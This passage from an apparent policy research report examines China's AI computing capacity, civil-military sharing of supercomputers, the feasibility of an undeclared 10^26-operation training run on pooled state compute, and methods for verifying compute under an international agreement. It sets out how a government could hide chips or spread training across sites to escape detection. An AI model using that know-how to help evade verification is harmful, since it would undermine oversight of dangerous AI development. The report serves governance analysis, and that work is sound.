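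The experts Reuters interviewed thought China wanted recognition for its chip design. Xinhua's *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026) presented the result as proof that American sanctions had failed. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that Beijing hoped people would draw that conclusion and ignore the details. So far, no other disclosures have followed LineShine. TOP500 (2026) reported that the November list contained no other big new system from China.

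### Military customers at civilian centers

Civil-military fusion (军民融合) is China's policy of sharing technology, facilities and suppliers between civilian and military users. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that Hu Jintao introduced the term in 2007 and Xi Jinping made it central to defense policy. Officials have used the term less in public in recent years, but CSET sees no change in their aims.

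A supercomputing center's capacity figure is the same whether a weather forecaster or a missile designer uses its machines. The center sells processor time, and its scheduling software assigns each job to free machines. Both users can submit jobs in the same way, and the missile work needs no separate building or special chips.

The most detailed evidence of such sharing comes from data allegedly stolen from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin. In February 2026 an anonymous account posted samples of what it said were more than 10 petabytes of the center's data. *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*, a CNN report by Yee, says the center serves more than 6,000 clients, including defense agencies. The samples included documents marked "secret" and simulations of bombs and missiles. The seller linked the data to a state aircraft maker, the National University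 of Defense Technology, and civilian research such as bioinformatics. CNN could not verify where the data came from, though several experts it spoke to initially judged the leak genuine. The samples CNN described concern engineering simulations, and CNN reported no sign of large-scale AI training.

Procurement records show that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has looked for outside computing power. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that in July 2024 a PLA unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer whose supplier could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. LineShine, with its 13.8 million cores, could supply that many core-hours in about 44 minutes, though its cores may be faster or slower than those the unit had in mind. Most of the requests McFaul and Bresnick reviewed were for chips to install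 on the military's own premises, and these could also be small, such as one laboratory's request for 16 H100s.

In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) examined more than 3,800 military and government records for the data company WireScreen. He found that military buyers increasingly used intermediaries, including companies that rent out computing, and that the paperwork often disguised American chips as parts of "domestic" servers. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* notes that the records don't show whether restricted chips reached the military.

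Searches for Nvidia products will also miss more of the military's computing as the military buys Chinese chips. A Reuters review of tenders and patents, published in Taipei Times (2025), found that PLA affiliates were already seeking and using Huawei chips.

The US Commerce Department has made a broader accusation. In April 2021 it put seven Chinese supercomputing organizations on its Entity List, which requires exporters to get a license before selling to them. They included the national centers in Jinan, Zhengzhou and Shenzhen, now the home of LineShine. The department said the seven were involved in building supercomputers "used by China's military actors", in military modernization or in weapons programs, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021). It accused them as a group and did not identify specific military work at any one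 center. Jinan's small Nvidia purchase in 2026 doesn't show military use, since a sanctioned center can buy graphics cards for civilian research.

The military can also benefit from AI training without using the chips itself. McFaul and Bresnick found PLA requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, including one for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles. They believe commercial companies, rather than the government, develop China's most capable models. A company could therefore train a model for ordinary customers in a civilian data center, and the PLA could adopt it later.

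### Whether the national total includes military computing

No available source shows whether MIIT's total includes military computing. The ministry's published survey notices concern data centers and their operators but don't mention military sites. CAICT names the eight industries with the most AI computing, from internet companies to transport, and the military isn't among them. Military servers could be missing from its data, or market researchers could have recorded them under government, education or manufacturing.

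The rest is inference. A civilian center that rents time to a defense institute probably reports its whole capacity, so the total would include the chips that do this military work. A cluster on a PLA base probably isn't counted, because the base would have little reason to register with a civilian ministry. Defense manufacturers must answer the NDA's yearly survey under their public names, but it is unclear whether their answers are included in the national total.

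Public contracts don't show the size of the military's own computing either. CSET found 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, and covered everything from robots to language software. The average contract would not pay for a large cluster, but CSET had no access to classified contracts, where such a purchase would most likely be. Nick Corvino of ChinaTalk, whose estimate of China's demand for computing included military-related work, wrote that military AI leaves "essentially no public trace".

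### Secrecy and ordinary explanations

Fear of sanctions explains what Chinese centers disclosed about their supercomputers better than a wish to hide the machines altogether. The centers kept OceanLight and Tianhe-3 out of the rankings but let scientists publish papers about work done on them. LineShine fits this explanation too. The Shenzhen center was already on the Entity List, so it had less to lose by announcing LineShine, which was made with Chinese technology. It did not name the factory that made the chips, probably the supplier that further sanctions could hurt most.

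Sanctions could also explain why MIIT doesn't separate Chinese chips from foreign ones. US officials could use an official count of Nvidia chips to see how many restricted products had reached China. Corvino suspects that private Chinese AI developers understate the computing they use, partly because export-control officials are watching and partly because low figures make the developers look efficient.

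Commercial confidentiality is enough to explain most of the missing tenant names and cluster sizes, since companies don't want rivals to know their customers or capacity. Other gaps come from poor data. For example, MIIT can't publish a list of chip owners if it sends its forms to data center landlords.

Given these explanations, the gaps would exist even without secret AI training, so they are only weak evidence of it. The explanations don't make such training less likely, though. Sharetronic's announcement would read the same whether its unnamed customer was a video app or a military institute.

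### How American disclosure compares

The United States has no official national total for AI computing. Private companies own most of the capacity and measure it in different ways, according to The Star's story on China's "dark compute". Most large American cloud companies also stay out of the Top500. Goodrich told Reuters that LineShine would not make the top five if they entered. Reuters also cited a 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, who found that Colossus, built by Elon Musk's xAI, was probably already more powerful than El Capitan. The ranking also omits some American defense systems, according to China Money Network's *China's LineShine Surpasses El Capitan in Global Supercomputer Rankings* (2026).

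The United States discloses more than China about some government machines. El Capitan belongs to a nuclear weapons laboratory, and its calculations for the weapons program are secret, but its location, speed, number of nodes and chip model (AMD's MI300A) are public. For China's LineShine, the location and speed are public but the chip's manufacturer isn't. For OceanLight and Tianhe-3, even the speeds are outsiders' estimates.

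The American government doesn't have a full view of private computing either. CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) criticizes it for lacking proper oversight of cloud computing that matters to national security. Beijing has operating data from 59 percent of the AI capacity it counts, so it may have a better routine view of its private data centers than Washington has of its own. Outsiders, however, can assess American capacity more easily, because they can estimate it from the accounts of the companies that own most of it. In China, two of the largest owners, Huawei and ByteDance, are not listed on a stock exchange.

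## Could pooled state compute host an undeclared training run?

China has many times the AI chips needed for a training run of 10^26 operations. A government planning an undeclared run of that size would probably do better with one large cluster than with a pool of city computing centers. Engineers can train one model across several distant sites, but the Chinese tests with a published chip count used only about a thousand chips each.

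### How much capacity a run needs

The formula in the first section gives the size of a run from the number and speed of its chips. Rearranged, it gives the combined peak speed that a run of a given size requires:

peak speed = total operations ÷ (running time in seconds × share of peak achieved)

Ninety days are 7.78 million seconds. At 40 percent of peak, a run of 10^26 operations therefore needs

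10^26 ÷ (7.78 × 10^6 × 0.4) = 3.2 × 10^19 FLOPS, or about 32 EFLOPS.

That is about 32,500 H100-equivalents. The table repeats the calculation for larger runs and compares each with the official total of 2,592 EFLOPS that Xinhua reported for the end of September 2026.

| Size of run (operations) | Peak speed needed (EFLOPS) | H100-equivalents | Share of national total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32 | 32,500 | 1.2% |
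| 5 × 10^26 | 161 | 163,000 | 6.2% |
| 10^27 | 322 | 325,000 | 12.4% |
| 2.5 × 10^27 | 804 | 813,000 | 31% |

The national total grew by an average of 136 EFLOPS a month between June and September. Companies added about enough capacity for a 10^26 run each week that summer, and a 10^27 run would need about ten weeks' growth.

The second row is the size of Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. In mid-2026 it was still the largest run for which Epoch AI had an estimate. Epoch AI found that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, starting from Grok 4, the largest runs reached 10^26 operations around mid-2024 and 2.5 × 10^27 by the summer of 2026. The 2026 figure is an extrapolation, since developers now rarely publish the size of their runs. A 10^26 run in late 2026 would be the size of the largest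 runs more than two years earlier, although developers now get better models from the same compute.

The results also depend on the assumed 40 percent utilization, which CAICT considers good for a training cluster. At 20 percent, a 10^26 run would need 64 EFLOPS, or 2.5 percent of the total. A developer that took six months instead of three could halve the number of chips.

The number of physical chips is larger than the number of H100 equivalents, because the average chip in China has only 0.38 of an H100's speed by ChinaTalk's count. About 86,000 average chips would provide the 32 EFLOPS.

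These percentages mean the run would fit within the national total, but not that a usable cluster exists. The total includes chips spread across hundreds of buildings, with different owners and incompatible software, and many of the chips are already in use.

### One large cluster

A site with 10,000 chips, the minimum for the official count of 52 large facilities, would be too small. The table shows how long several sites would need if each could use all its chips on one model at 40 percent of peak.

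| Site | Peak speed in FP16 (EFLOPS) | Time for 10^26 | Time for 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 average Chinese chips | 3.8 | 2.1 years | 21 years |
| China Mobile, Harbin | 6.9 | 14 months | 11 years |
| LineShine supercomputer, Shenzhen | 11 | 9 months | 7 years |
| Huawei, Horinger | 80 | 36 days | 1 year |
| Colossus 2, United States | about 1,140 | 2.5 days | 25 days |

The figure for Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, follows from Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, which puts Horinger's capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's. The Harbin figure assumes that China Mobile reports its capacity in FP16.

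The Harbin cluster's peak speed is nearly that of the cluster OpenAI used for GPT-4. According to data cited by CAICT, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 100 days on 25,000 Nvidia A100s, which have a combined peak of 7.8 EFLOPS. China Mobile manages more than 80 EFLOPS in total and would need about two-fifths of that in one place to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days.

Huawei's campus at Horinger is already large enough to host a 10^26 FLOP training run. Epoch AI estimates that a building that opened there in August 2026 doubled the site's capacity by adding the equivalent of 40,000 H100s. That building alone could complete the run in about 73 days. The campus's computing equipment uses 170 megawatts. At the same ratio of power to speed, the run would need about 68 megawatts, or about 1 percent of the AI data center capacity that China Mobile has contracted for.

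Horinger's chips belong to Huawei, which is officially owned by its employees, so the site is not strictly state compute. Neither is the data center DeepSeek is building in Inner Mongolia. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips there and use them for inference, with no current plans for training. The largest sites in China may therefore belong to companies that the government would have to persuade or order to take part.

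Chinese chips may also not work together reliably in such numbers. Sugon has reported full training runs on only about 10,000 of the cards in its 100,000-card cluster. The internet company Meituan, however, said it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible. If Meituan's chips ran at the average speed of chips in China, a cluster of that size would need about five months to perform 10^26 operations.

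Blablová and Rahman expect Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips where they can, because the software for Chinese chips is weaker. Training on Chinese chips is possible but costs more, and the extra cost would deter a government less if it cared more about the result than the price.

### What distant sites have to exchange

If no single state-owned cluster is large enough, several could train the same model together. Whether that is practical depends on how the developer divides the work.

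The chips inside a server often use tensor parallelism, in which they split a single matrix multiplication and must combine their partial results many times during each training step. Even a delay of a few milliseconds would leave them idle most of the time, so they have to be close together. Pipeline parallelism requires less communication. Different chips handle different layers of the model and pass intermediate results to the chips handling the next layers.

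Data parallelism is the simplest way to split training across distant sites. Each site keeps a complete copy of the model and processes its own part of the data. In each step, it calculates a gradient, the set of changes to the model's parameters that should improve its answers. The sites average their gradients and apply the same update to their copies before the next step. They therefore exchange data only once per step, as Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* explains.

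Take a model with one trillion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens of training data. At six operations per parameter per token, training it takes 10^26 operations. If each step processes 63 million tokens, the largest batch that DeepSeek used for its V3 model, the run has about 265,000 steps. To finish in 90 days, each step can take 29 seconds. The gradient has one trillion numbers of 16 bits each, or 16 terabits. The time to send it depends on the link:

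| Link between sites | Time to send 16 terabits |
|---|---|
| Business internet connection, 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| One fast optical channel, 800 gigabits per second | 20 seconds |
| One pair of fibers with 64 such channels | 0.3 seconds |

An ordinary internet connection between sites would make training about 50 times slower. A single optical channel would make each step up to two-thirds longer, unless the sites could send part of the gradient while still calculating the rest. A whole fiber pair would slow training by about 1 percent.

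Distance alone adds little time, because a delay of a few milliseconds is negligible compared with a 29-second step. But long lines are harder to run at full capacity. When China Mobile presented a new router for linking AI centers in March 2026, it listed slow reactions to congestion over long distances and uneven loads on the optical channels among the problems to solve, according to Huanqiu's *中国移动发布原创智算互联技术及全球首台百T级智算互联设备样机*.

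Epoch AI modeled a much larger case, with 23 American sites on a fiber network 4,800 kilometers long. The sites would use 10 gigawatts to train a model with 72 trillion parameters in a run of 5 × 10^28 operations. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centers, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. The plan assumes new sites with identical Nvidia servers, which are much easier to combine than China's existing centers. Even so, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get enough power, because every extra link can fail and complicates the software.

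Some of the largest AI developers already train models at more than one site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a model that one company trained at many locations. According to Epoch AI, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. These companies controlled their own hardware and had some of the world's most experienced engineers.

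### Methods that send less data

Researchers have also found ways to train with much slower links. The best known is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Each site trains its copy of the model for a number of steps, H, without contacting the others. Then the sites compare how far their copies have moved from the last shared version:

average change = sum of (shared model − site's own model after H steps) ÷ number of sites

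The system uses this average to update the shared model and sends the new version back to every site. Because the sites communicate once every H steps, total traffic falls by a factor of H. However, the copies may drift apart between exchanges, which could make the final model worse.

The first versions of DiLoCo still required all sites to finish before any could continue. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They divided the model into 24 pieces and had each site send one piece per step to a central program, which merges what has arrived and returns an updated piece. The sites keep training during the exchange. A site that breaks down can rejoin later with a recent copy of the model from another site.

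In the example above, sending a twenty-fourth of the model every 29 seconds would require an average of 23 gigabits per second in each direction. An ordinary connection between data centers could carry that.

The published results are good but come from small models. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization. In simulations with eight data centers, the paper's method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism.

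Douillard and Rush's team used the method to train a 5-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^22 operations, less than a three-thousandth of 10^26. The model scored an average of 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for one trained the ordinary way. The team found that the method compared better with ordinary training as models grew, but it only compared models of up to 9 billion parameters. The results for more than a million chips come from simulations of hardware failures, and the real experiments used thousands of chips at most.

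The largest run over the public internet is closer to the size in question. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, or about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Volunteers could join or leave during the run, and each had to provide at least eight Nvidia B200s. They exchanged updates every 30 steps and sent only the largest 1.6 percent of the changes, in compressed form, which made each update 146 times smaller. The model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had nearly twice as much training data. It did worse than Llama 2 70B on some other tests.

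A 10^26 FLOP training run would use about 210 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI concluded that training over the internet is technically feasible even at the size of the leading models, but that the groups attempting it are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. The Chinese government is in a different position because the chips are already in the country and the state-owned telecom companies have the fiber.

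### The Chinese tests

Chinese companies work openly on training across several centers. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (周, 孙 et al., 2025), a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories, defines this as combining different AI computing centers to train one model. China Telecom and several hardware makers helped with the paper. It reports the usual industry argument that models with trillions of parameters will need 10,000 to 100,000 cards, and that putting that many in one cluster causes serious technical and energy problems.

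All three state telecom operators have announced tests:

| Company | Distance | Model size (parameters) | Chips | Speed compared with one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Unicom | 300 km | – | – | Over 95% |
| China Mobile | – | 70 billion | – | Over 98% |
| China Telecom | 120 km | 175 billion | 1,024 | Over 95% |
| China Telecom | 500 km | 177 billion | 1,024 | – |

China Unicom ran its test from its center in Lingang, Shanghai. According to CAICT, the network inside the sites had more than 16 times the bandwidth of the link between them, so the result didn't depend on an unrealistically fast connection. CAICT doesn't disclose the model, the number or type of chips, or how long the test ran.

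China Mobile ran its test at the Luquan center in Hebei with equipment makers H3C and Lumentum. The test used 800-gigabit Ethernet, which cut the cost of sending each bit by 40 percent and power use by 35 percent. CAICT gives the model's size but again omits the number of chips and the duration, and here also omits the distance. In March 2026 China Mobile said its new router, still a prototype, would allow sites more than 100 kilometers apart to reach 98 percent of a single cluster's efficiency, Huanqiu reported.

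The China Telecom tests are more informative because the company disclosed the number of chips. MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training* describes the 120-kilometer test, which used installed fiber and combined data and pipeline parallelism. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* covers the longer test, which also used installed fiber. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*, a journal article by researchers from China Telecom and Huawei, also reports on a field test.

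The percentages give the linked sites' speed relative to the same chips in one place, not to the chips' peak speed. If a single cluster reaches 40 percent of peak, linked sites at 95 percent efficiency reach 38 percent. The 90-day run would then take about 95 days, so on these results distance would hardly slow training.

But a large run demands more of the link than a small test does. If 1,024 chips need a minute to process a batch of data, 30 times as many chips could process it in about two seconds. The gradient would still be the same size, so the link would have to be much faster. Developers can use larger batches to give the link more time, but beyond a certain size, larger batches improve the model less and less. Even if all of China Telecom's chips were as fast as H100s, its test used only about 3 percent of the computing speed needed to finish a 10^26 run in 90 days.

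A short test also shows little about reliability. A network can run at 98 percent efficiency for an hour and still cause repeated interruptions over three months. None of the four announcements, as reported, shows that the partners trained a model from start to finish.

China also has a national research network that could host larger tests of this kind. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog article by the data center contractor Introl, describes the Future Network Test Facility, which opened in December 2025 and connects 40 cities with about 55,000 kilometers of fiber. The article, which is promotional, repeats a claim that the network achieves 98 percent of a single data center's efficiency. The connection between the cities doesn't imply that they have trained a model together.

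### Obstacles to pooling many centers

The centers' small size may be the largest obstacle. A 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days would need more than 320 centers of 100 PFLOPS, or about 80 the size of Wuhan's 400 PFLOPS center. Douillard and Rush's team mostly tested eight groups of chips and never more than 16. With hundreds of groups, each would process only a small share of the data between exchanges, and no published experiment at this scale shows how good the resulting model would be.

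In the simplest arrangement, each site must also have enough memory for a full copy of the model. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed eight B200s for 72 billion parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters would need over 100 B200s at every site, or several times as many ordinary Chinese cards. A center with a thousand cards could hold such a model, but it would contribute very little computing.

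A pool of medium-sized sites is more realistic. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that distributed training could let sites with around 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together. Seven sites with 5,000 H100s each could provide the 32 EFLOPS. With chips of average Chinese speed, it would take about 17 sites. Researchers have tested distributed training across similar numbers of sites, but with far smaller models.

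Mixing chips is less of a problem than it was a few years ago. In one Google experiment, half of the groups used one generation of Google's chips and half used another, and the slowest group was 18 percent slower than the fastest. The groups did not all wait for each other, but the resulting model was about as good as one from a run in which they did. However, both generations came from Google and used the same software. In a pool of Chinese centers, engineers would have to adapt the training program for each maker's chips and check that all versions produce nearly the same results. A planner could avoid most of this work by choosing only centers with Huawei chips, but those centers are also the busiest.

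Failures become more frequent as a run uses more chips. If each chip caused one interruption a year, as Google's researchers assume in their simulations, a run with 86,000 chips would have an interruption about every six minutes. In a simulation with 150,000 chips, a conventional run that could not continue without its failed chips spent 72 percent of its time on useful work. Dividing the chips into eight independent groups raised this to 98 percent. In this respect, several loosely connected sites could have an advantage over one tightly connected cluster.

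The chips would also have to be available. Centers that rent out computing left 2.4 billion card-hours unused in 2025, about 13 times what a 10^26 run would take on average Chinese chips. At the end of that year, the NDA's platform could send jobs to 110 EFLOPS of computing, more than three times the required speed. Neither figure shows how many good chips were free in the same place for three months. Google's method can use capacity that is available only some of the time. In one test, increasing the number of groups from four to 16 for part of a run cut training time by 38 percent, and the model was just as good. But that model had only 2 billion parameters, and a planner would still need a core of chips that were always available.

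Where chips are already in use, the government would have to displace paying customers. It could afford the roughly 690 million yuan that a 10^26 run would cost at the price assumed earlier, but companies that suddenly lost their capacity for three months would complain. State telecom operators could more easily do the training on new clusters before renting them out.

Finally, many people would know something about the run. Each center has its own operators and network engineers, so a pool of 17 sites would involve many more people than one cluster. Chip makers also often send staff to fix hardware problems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes workers like these as possible whistleblowers, but says the value of whistleblower programs depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Most technicians would know only that a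 large job was running, but the developers would know what they were training and, under an agreement, whether they had to declare it.

### How feasible it would be

An undeclared run is most plausible at a single site and at a scale of 10^26 operations. It would take about 1 percent of the country's capacity, and at least one Chinese campus has enough chips. State-owned companies also have relevant experience. A 10^26 run would be five to six times as large as the one that probably produced China Mobile's 200-billion-parameter model. China Mobile and China Telecom operate both the data centers and the networks between them, so a run across several of their sites wouldn't require cooperation from Alibaba or dozens of city governments.

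The main reason to doubt that pooled state compute could host an undeclared run is that no one has publicly trained a 10^26 FLOP model on Chinese chips. The best-documented state-owned machines, in Harbin and Shenzhen, would need 9 to 14 months for such a run. Large runs often fail because of software or organizational problems even when there is enough hardware, and a secret team could ask fewer outside engineers for help. A developer would also need good training data and many smaller experiments before the main run, and those experiments would increase the total compute needed.

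A 10^26 run at one large site seems feasible for China in late 2026 if a company with such a site and an experienced development team takes part. A run across a handful of sites with the same kind of chips is plausible but unproven. Pooling hundreds of city computing centers, the most obvious meaning of "pooled state compute", looks impractical.

A 10^27 run would be much harder to host. To finish in 90 days, it would need about four times Horinger's capacity, or some 860,000 average Chinese chips. Horinger alone would take a year, and Huawei could do little else there in that time. Several very large sites could share the work, as OpenAI's did for GPT-4.5, but they would almost certainly include facilities that belong to private companies and already have customers. Hosting the run will become easier if national capacity keeps growing. At the government's 2030 target of 9,800 EFLOPS, the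 same 90-day run would use 3.3 percent of the total.

No international agreement in force requires China to report its training runs, so a run there can't yet be undeclared in the sense of breaching a duty to report it. None of the official statistics, company announcements and technical papers described above documents a secret run of this size on state compute. They probably wouldn't even if one had taken place, because capacity figures don't show what the chips are used for and the companies chose which tests to publicize.

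## What would turn the statistics into a declaration others could check?

Other governments could check China's AI computing only if Beijing replaced its national total with a list of each site's owner, chips, network and permitted uses. Chinese agencies already hold parts of such a list. Inspectors could start counting chips soon after an agreement, but most methods for confirming what the chips compute are not ready.

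### One center as a statistic and as a declaration

Take an invented center with 10,000 AI chips of 1 PFLOPS each, the same size as the cluster in the 90-day example. In the national statistics it is 10 EFLOPS out of 2,592. A usable declaration would contain much more:

| Item | Entry in the declaration |
|---|---|
| Location | Address, coordinates and a floor plan of three halls |
| Owners | A telecom operator owns the building, a city company 8,000 chips and a private cloud company 2,000 |
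| Chip inventory | 10,000 chips by model, serial number and rack |
| Network layout | Halls 1 and 2 form one cluster of 8,000 chips; hall 3 has 16 separate groups of 125 |
| Permitted workloads | Inference and fine-tuning; no training run above 10^25 operations without notice |

The network layout shows which halls inspectors need to watch. At 40 percent of peak speed, the 8,000 linked chips would reach 10^25 operations in 36 days, while a single group in hall 3 would need more than six years. Chinese officials already seem to know the sites' addresses and operators, but there is no sign that they record network layouts.

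Baker and colleagues separate declarations of ownership from declarations of use. Ownership declarations cover the first few rows of the table. Use declarations are far more sensitive because they include the models, the training data and the code. An enemy could use a list of sites to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A list of sites and owners is therefore easier to agree on than a declaration of use.

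The number of sites on the list depends on the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. One would regulate clusters above 100 PFLOPS, the size of a small city computing center in China, and ban those above 10 EFLOPS, the size of the invented center. Another would monitor anything above 16 H100s, which would cover nearly all of China's more than 500 AI centers.

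An agreement would need several checks, and a government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest.

### Matching chips against production and sales

Auditors can start with bookkeeping:

missing chips = produced + imported − exported − scrapped − declared

A large remainder would mean somebody has chips that aren't listed at any site. The check can reveal hidden chips even if their owner has spread them over many small sites. Partly for that reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than rely on finding secret data centers.

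Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could already track newly made chips, because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the most advanced lithography machines. Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, but warn that chips already in use are harder to trace. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's database, Koopmanschap and Barten count 15.7 million with a known owner. Another 1.12 million are attributed to China but not to a specific company.

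In China, auditors would have trouble verifying both imports and production. Smuggled chips have no reliable sales record, and estimates of their number vary more than fivefold. If Nvidia shared its serial-number records, an auditor could recognize a server in Hohhot that Nvidia had sold to a buyer in Malaysia. But declaring smuggled chips would give American prosecutors evidence, so the owners would want to leave them out. Washington might have to promise not to use the declaration in smuggling cases. Scher and Thiergart's approach depends on preventing smuggling, so it doesn't address the smuggled chips already in China.

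Only the makers of Chinese-made chips, and perhaps their government, know how many are produced, and outside estimates differ widely. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that outsiders can't track. China would then have to admit foreign monitors to its chip plants or close them, a much bigger demand than a list of data centers. Sales records from foreign memory makers could set a rough upper limit on Chinese output, but they would miss any chips with Chinese-made memory.

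### Inspecting the declared sites

Scher and Thiergart say that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them. Inspectors would visit each site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. They wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a share f of the listed chips is missing and inspectors look for n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

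1 − (1 − f)^n

If 500 of the invented center's 10,000 chips had gone elsewhere, inspectors checking 60 serial numbers would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. They would also open racks at random and compare the contents with the list to find extra chips. They could trace cables to test the declared network layout. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the design of nuclear facilities during construction, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centers to rule out hidden rooms.

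These visits would reveal false inventories and chips removed from a declared site, but they can't reveal undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues therefore treat cameras and inspections as supplements to stronger methods.

Chips could also prove their location remotely by replying to timed signals from servers in known places. A quick reply shows that the chip is nearby, because no signal travels faster than light. The method needs new chips or an extra processor beside each old one, and anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

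China has only 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips, so a first round of visits to the largest ones would be manageable. Sites with military users would be harder to inspect, but the two sides could agree to keep inspectors out of certain rooms and measure the electricity supplied to those rooms instead. A closed room limited to 1 megawatt could run about 1,000 H100s, which would take eight years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations.

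Closing a room to inspectors doesn't help if civilian and military jobs share the same machines, as they reportedly do at the Tianjin supercomputing center. China would have to either move the military work to a small, fixed set of machines or accept an automated check that reveals only whether a job broke the rules.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Satellites can search without the other country's permission. They look mainly for cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as a site gets smaller:

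| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Typical cooling | Visibility from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and offices | Hard to distinguish |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container | No distinctive feature |

Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10 MW limit on one image classifier, which found every data center above that size in its sample and missed four smaller ones. They caution that a single study can't establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government actively hides them, though the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

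Chinese chips would make a hidden site easier to detect because they use more electricity for the same computing speed. Huawei's Horinger campus supplies its computing equipment with about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly twice the figure in the table. At that rate, a hidden site using Huawei chips to match the speed of 10,000 H100s would draw about 21 megawatts.

But China wouldn't need a secret building, because those 21 megawatts correspond to 8,400 standard racks, or 0.05 percent of the racks in use nationwide. A satellite would show an ordinary data center, with no sign that one hall held undeclared AI chips. Electricity records wouldn't reveal the chips either, and foreign monitors would need the utility's cooperation to get the records.

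Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider the sea a less likely hiding place than underground sites or disguised factories. They estimate that training on 100,000 H100s would take 150 to 200 megawatts. The Chinese company Highlander runs the only commercial underwater data centers, and its partly submerged site near Shanghai was using 2.3 megawatts in May 2026. Power and cooling for a larger site would be feasible, and the main problem would be repairs. Even on land, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained a model on 16,384 chips.

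### Confirming what the chips compute

Inspectors could audit computing the way accountants audit money. The hypothetical center has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. A training run of 10^25 operations would use about 6.9 million of them at 40 percent of peak performance. If the center can prove how it used at least 14.7 million chip-hours, too few remain for a forbidden run of that size.

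This works less well for a whole country. If auditors could account for 90 percent of China's capacity, the remaining 10 percent could still perform 8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. The unexplained computing time would be scattered over many sites, but better distributed training methods make it more useful.

Baker and colleagues describe several ways to test an operator's account of its chip-hours:

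- Verifiers repeat random parts of a declared training run on chips they trust and compare the results. An operator may be able to fabricate a run that passes, so they need further tests for fakes.
- Sensors measure power use, which should match the declared work. One sensor per rack is cheaper than one per chip but leaves a larger error.
- Devices on the network sample the data passing between chips. The strongest versions require new hardware next to the chips and access to unencrypted traffic.
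- The chips themselves sign a record of the code and data they used. Researchers have repeatedly broken security features of this kind, and replacing 4 million H100s with safer chips would cost around $120 billion.

All of these methods could be circumvented unless much more research is done. Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 that engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in less than two years, but that most other methods would take years. As a fallback, Koopmanschap and Barten propose switching off any chips whose work remains in doubt and verifying that they stay off.

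A simpler option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside. Such a group can answer text questions but can't exchange data with other groups fast enough for a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access but wouldn't have to see any code.

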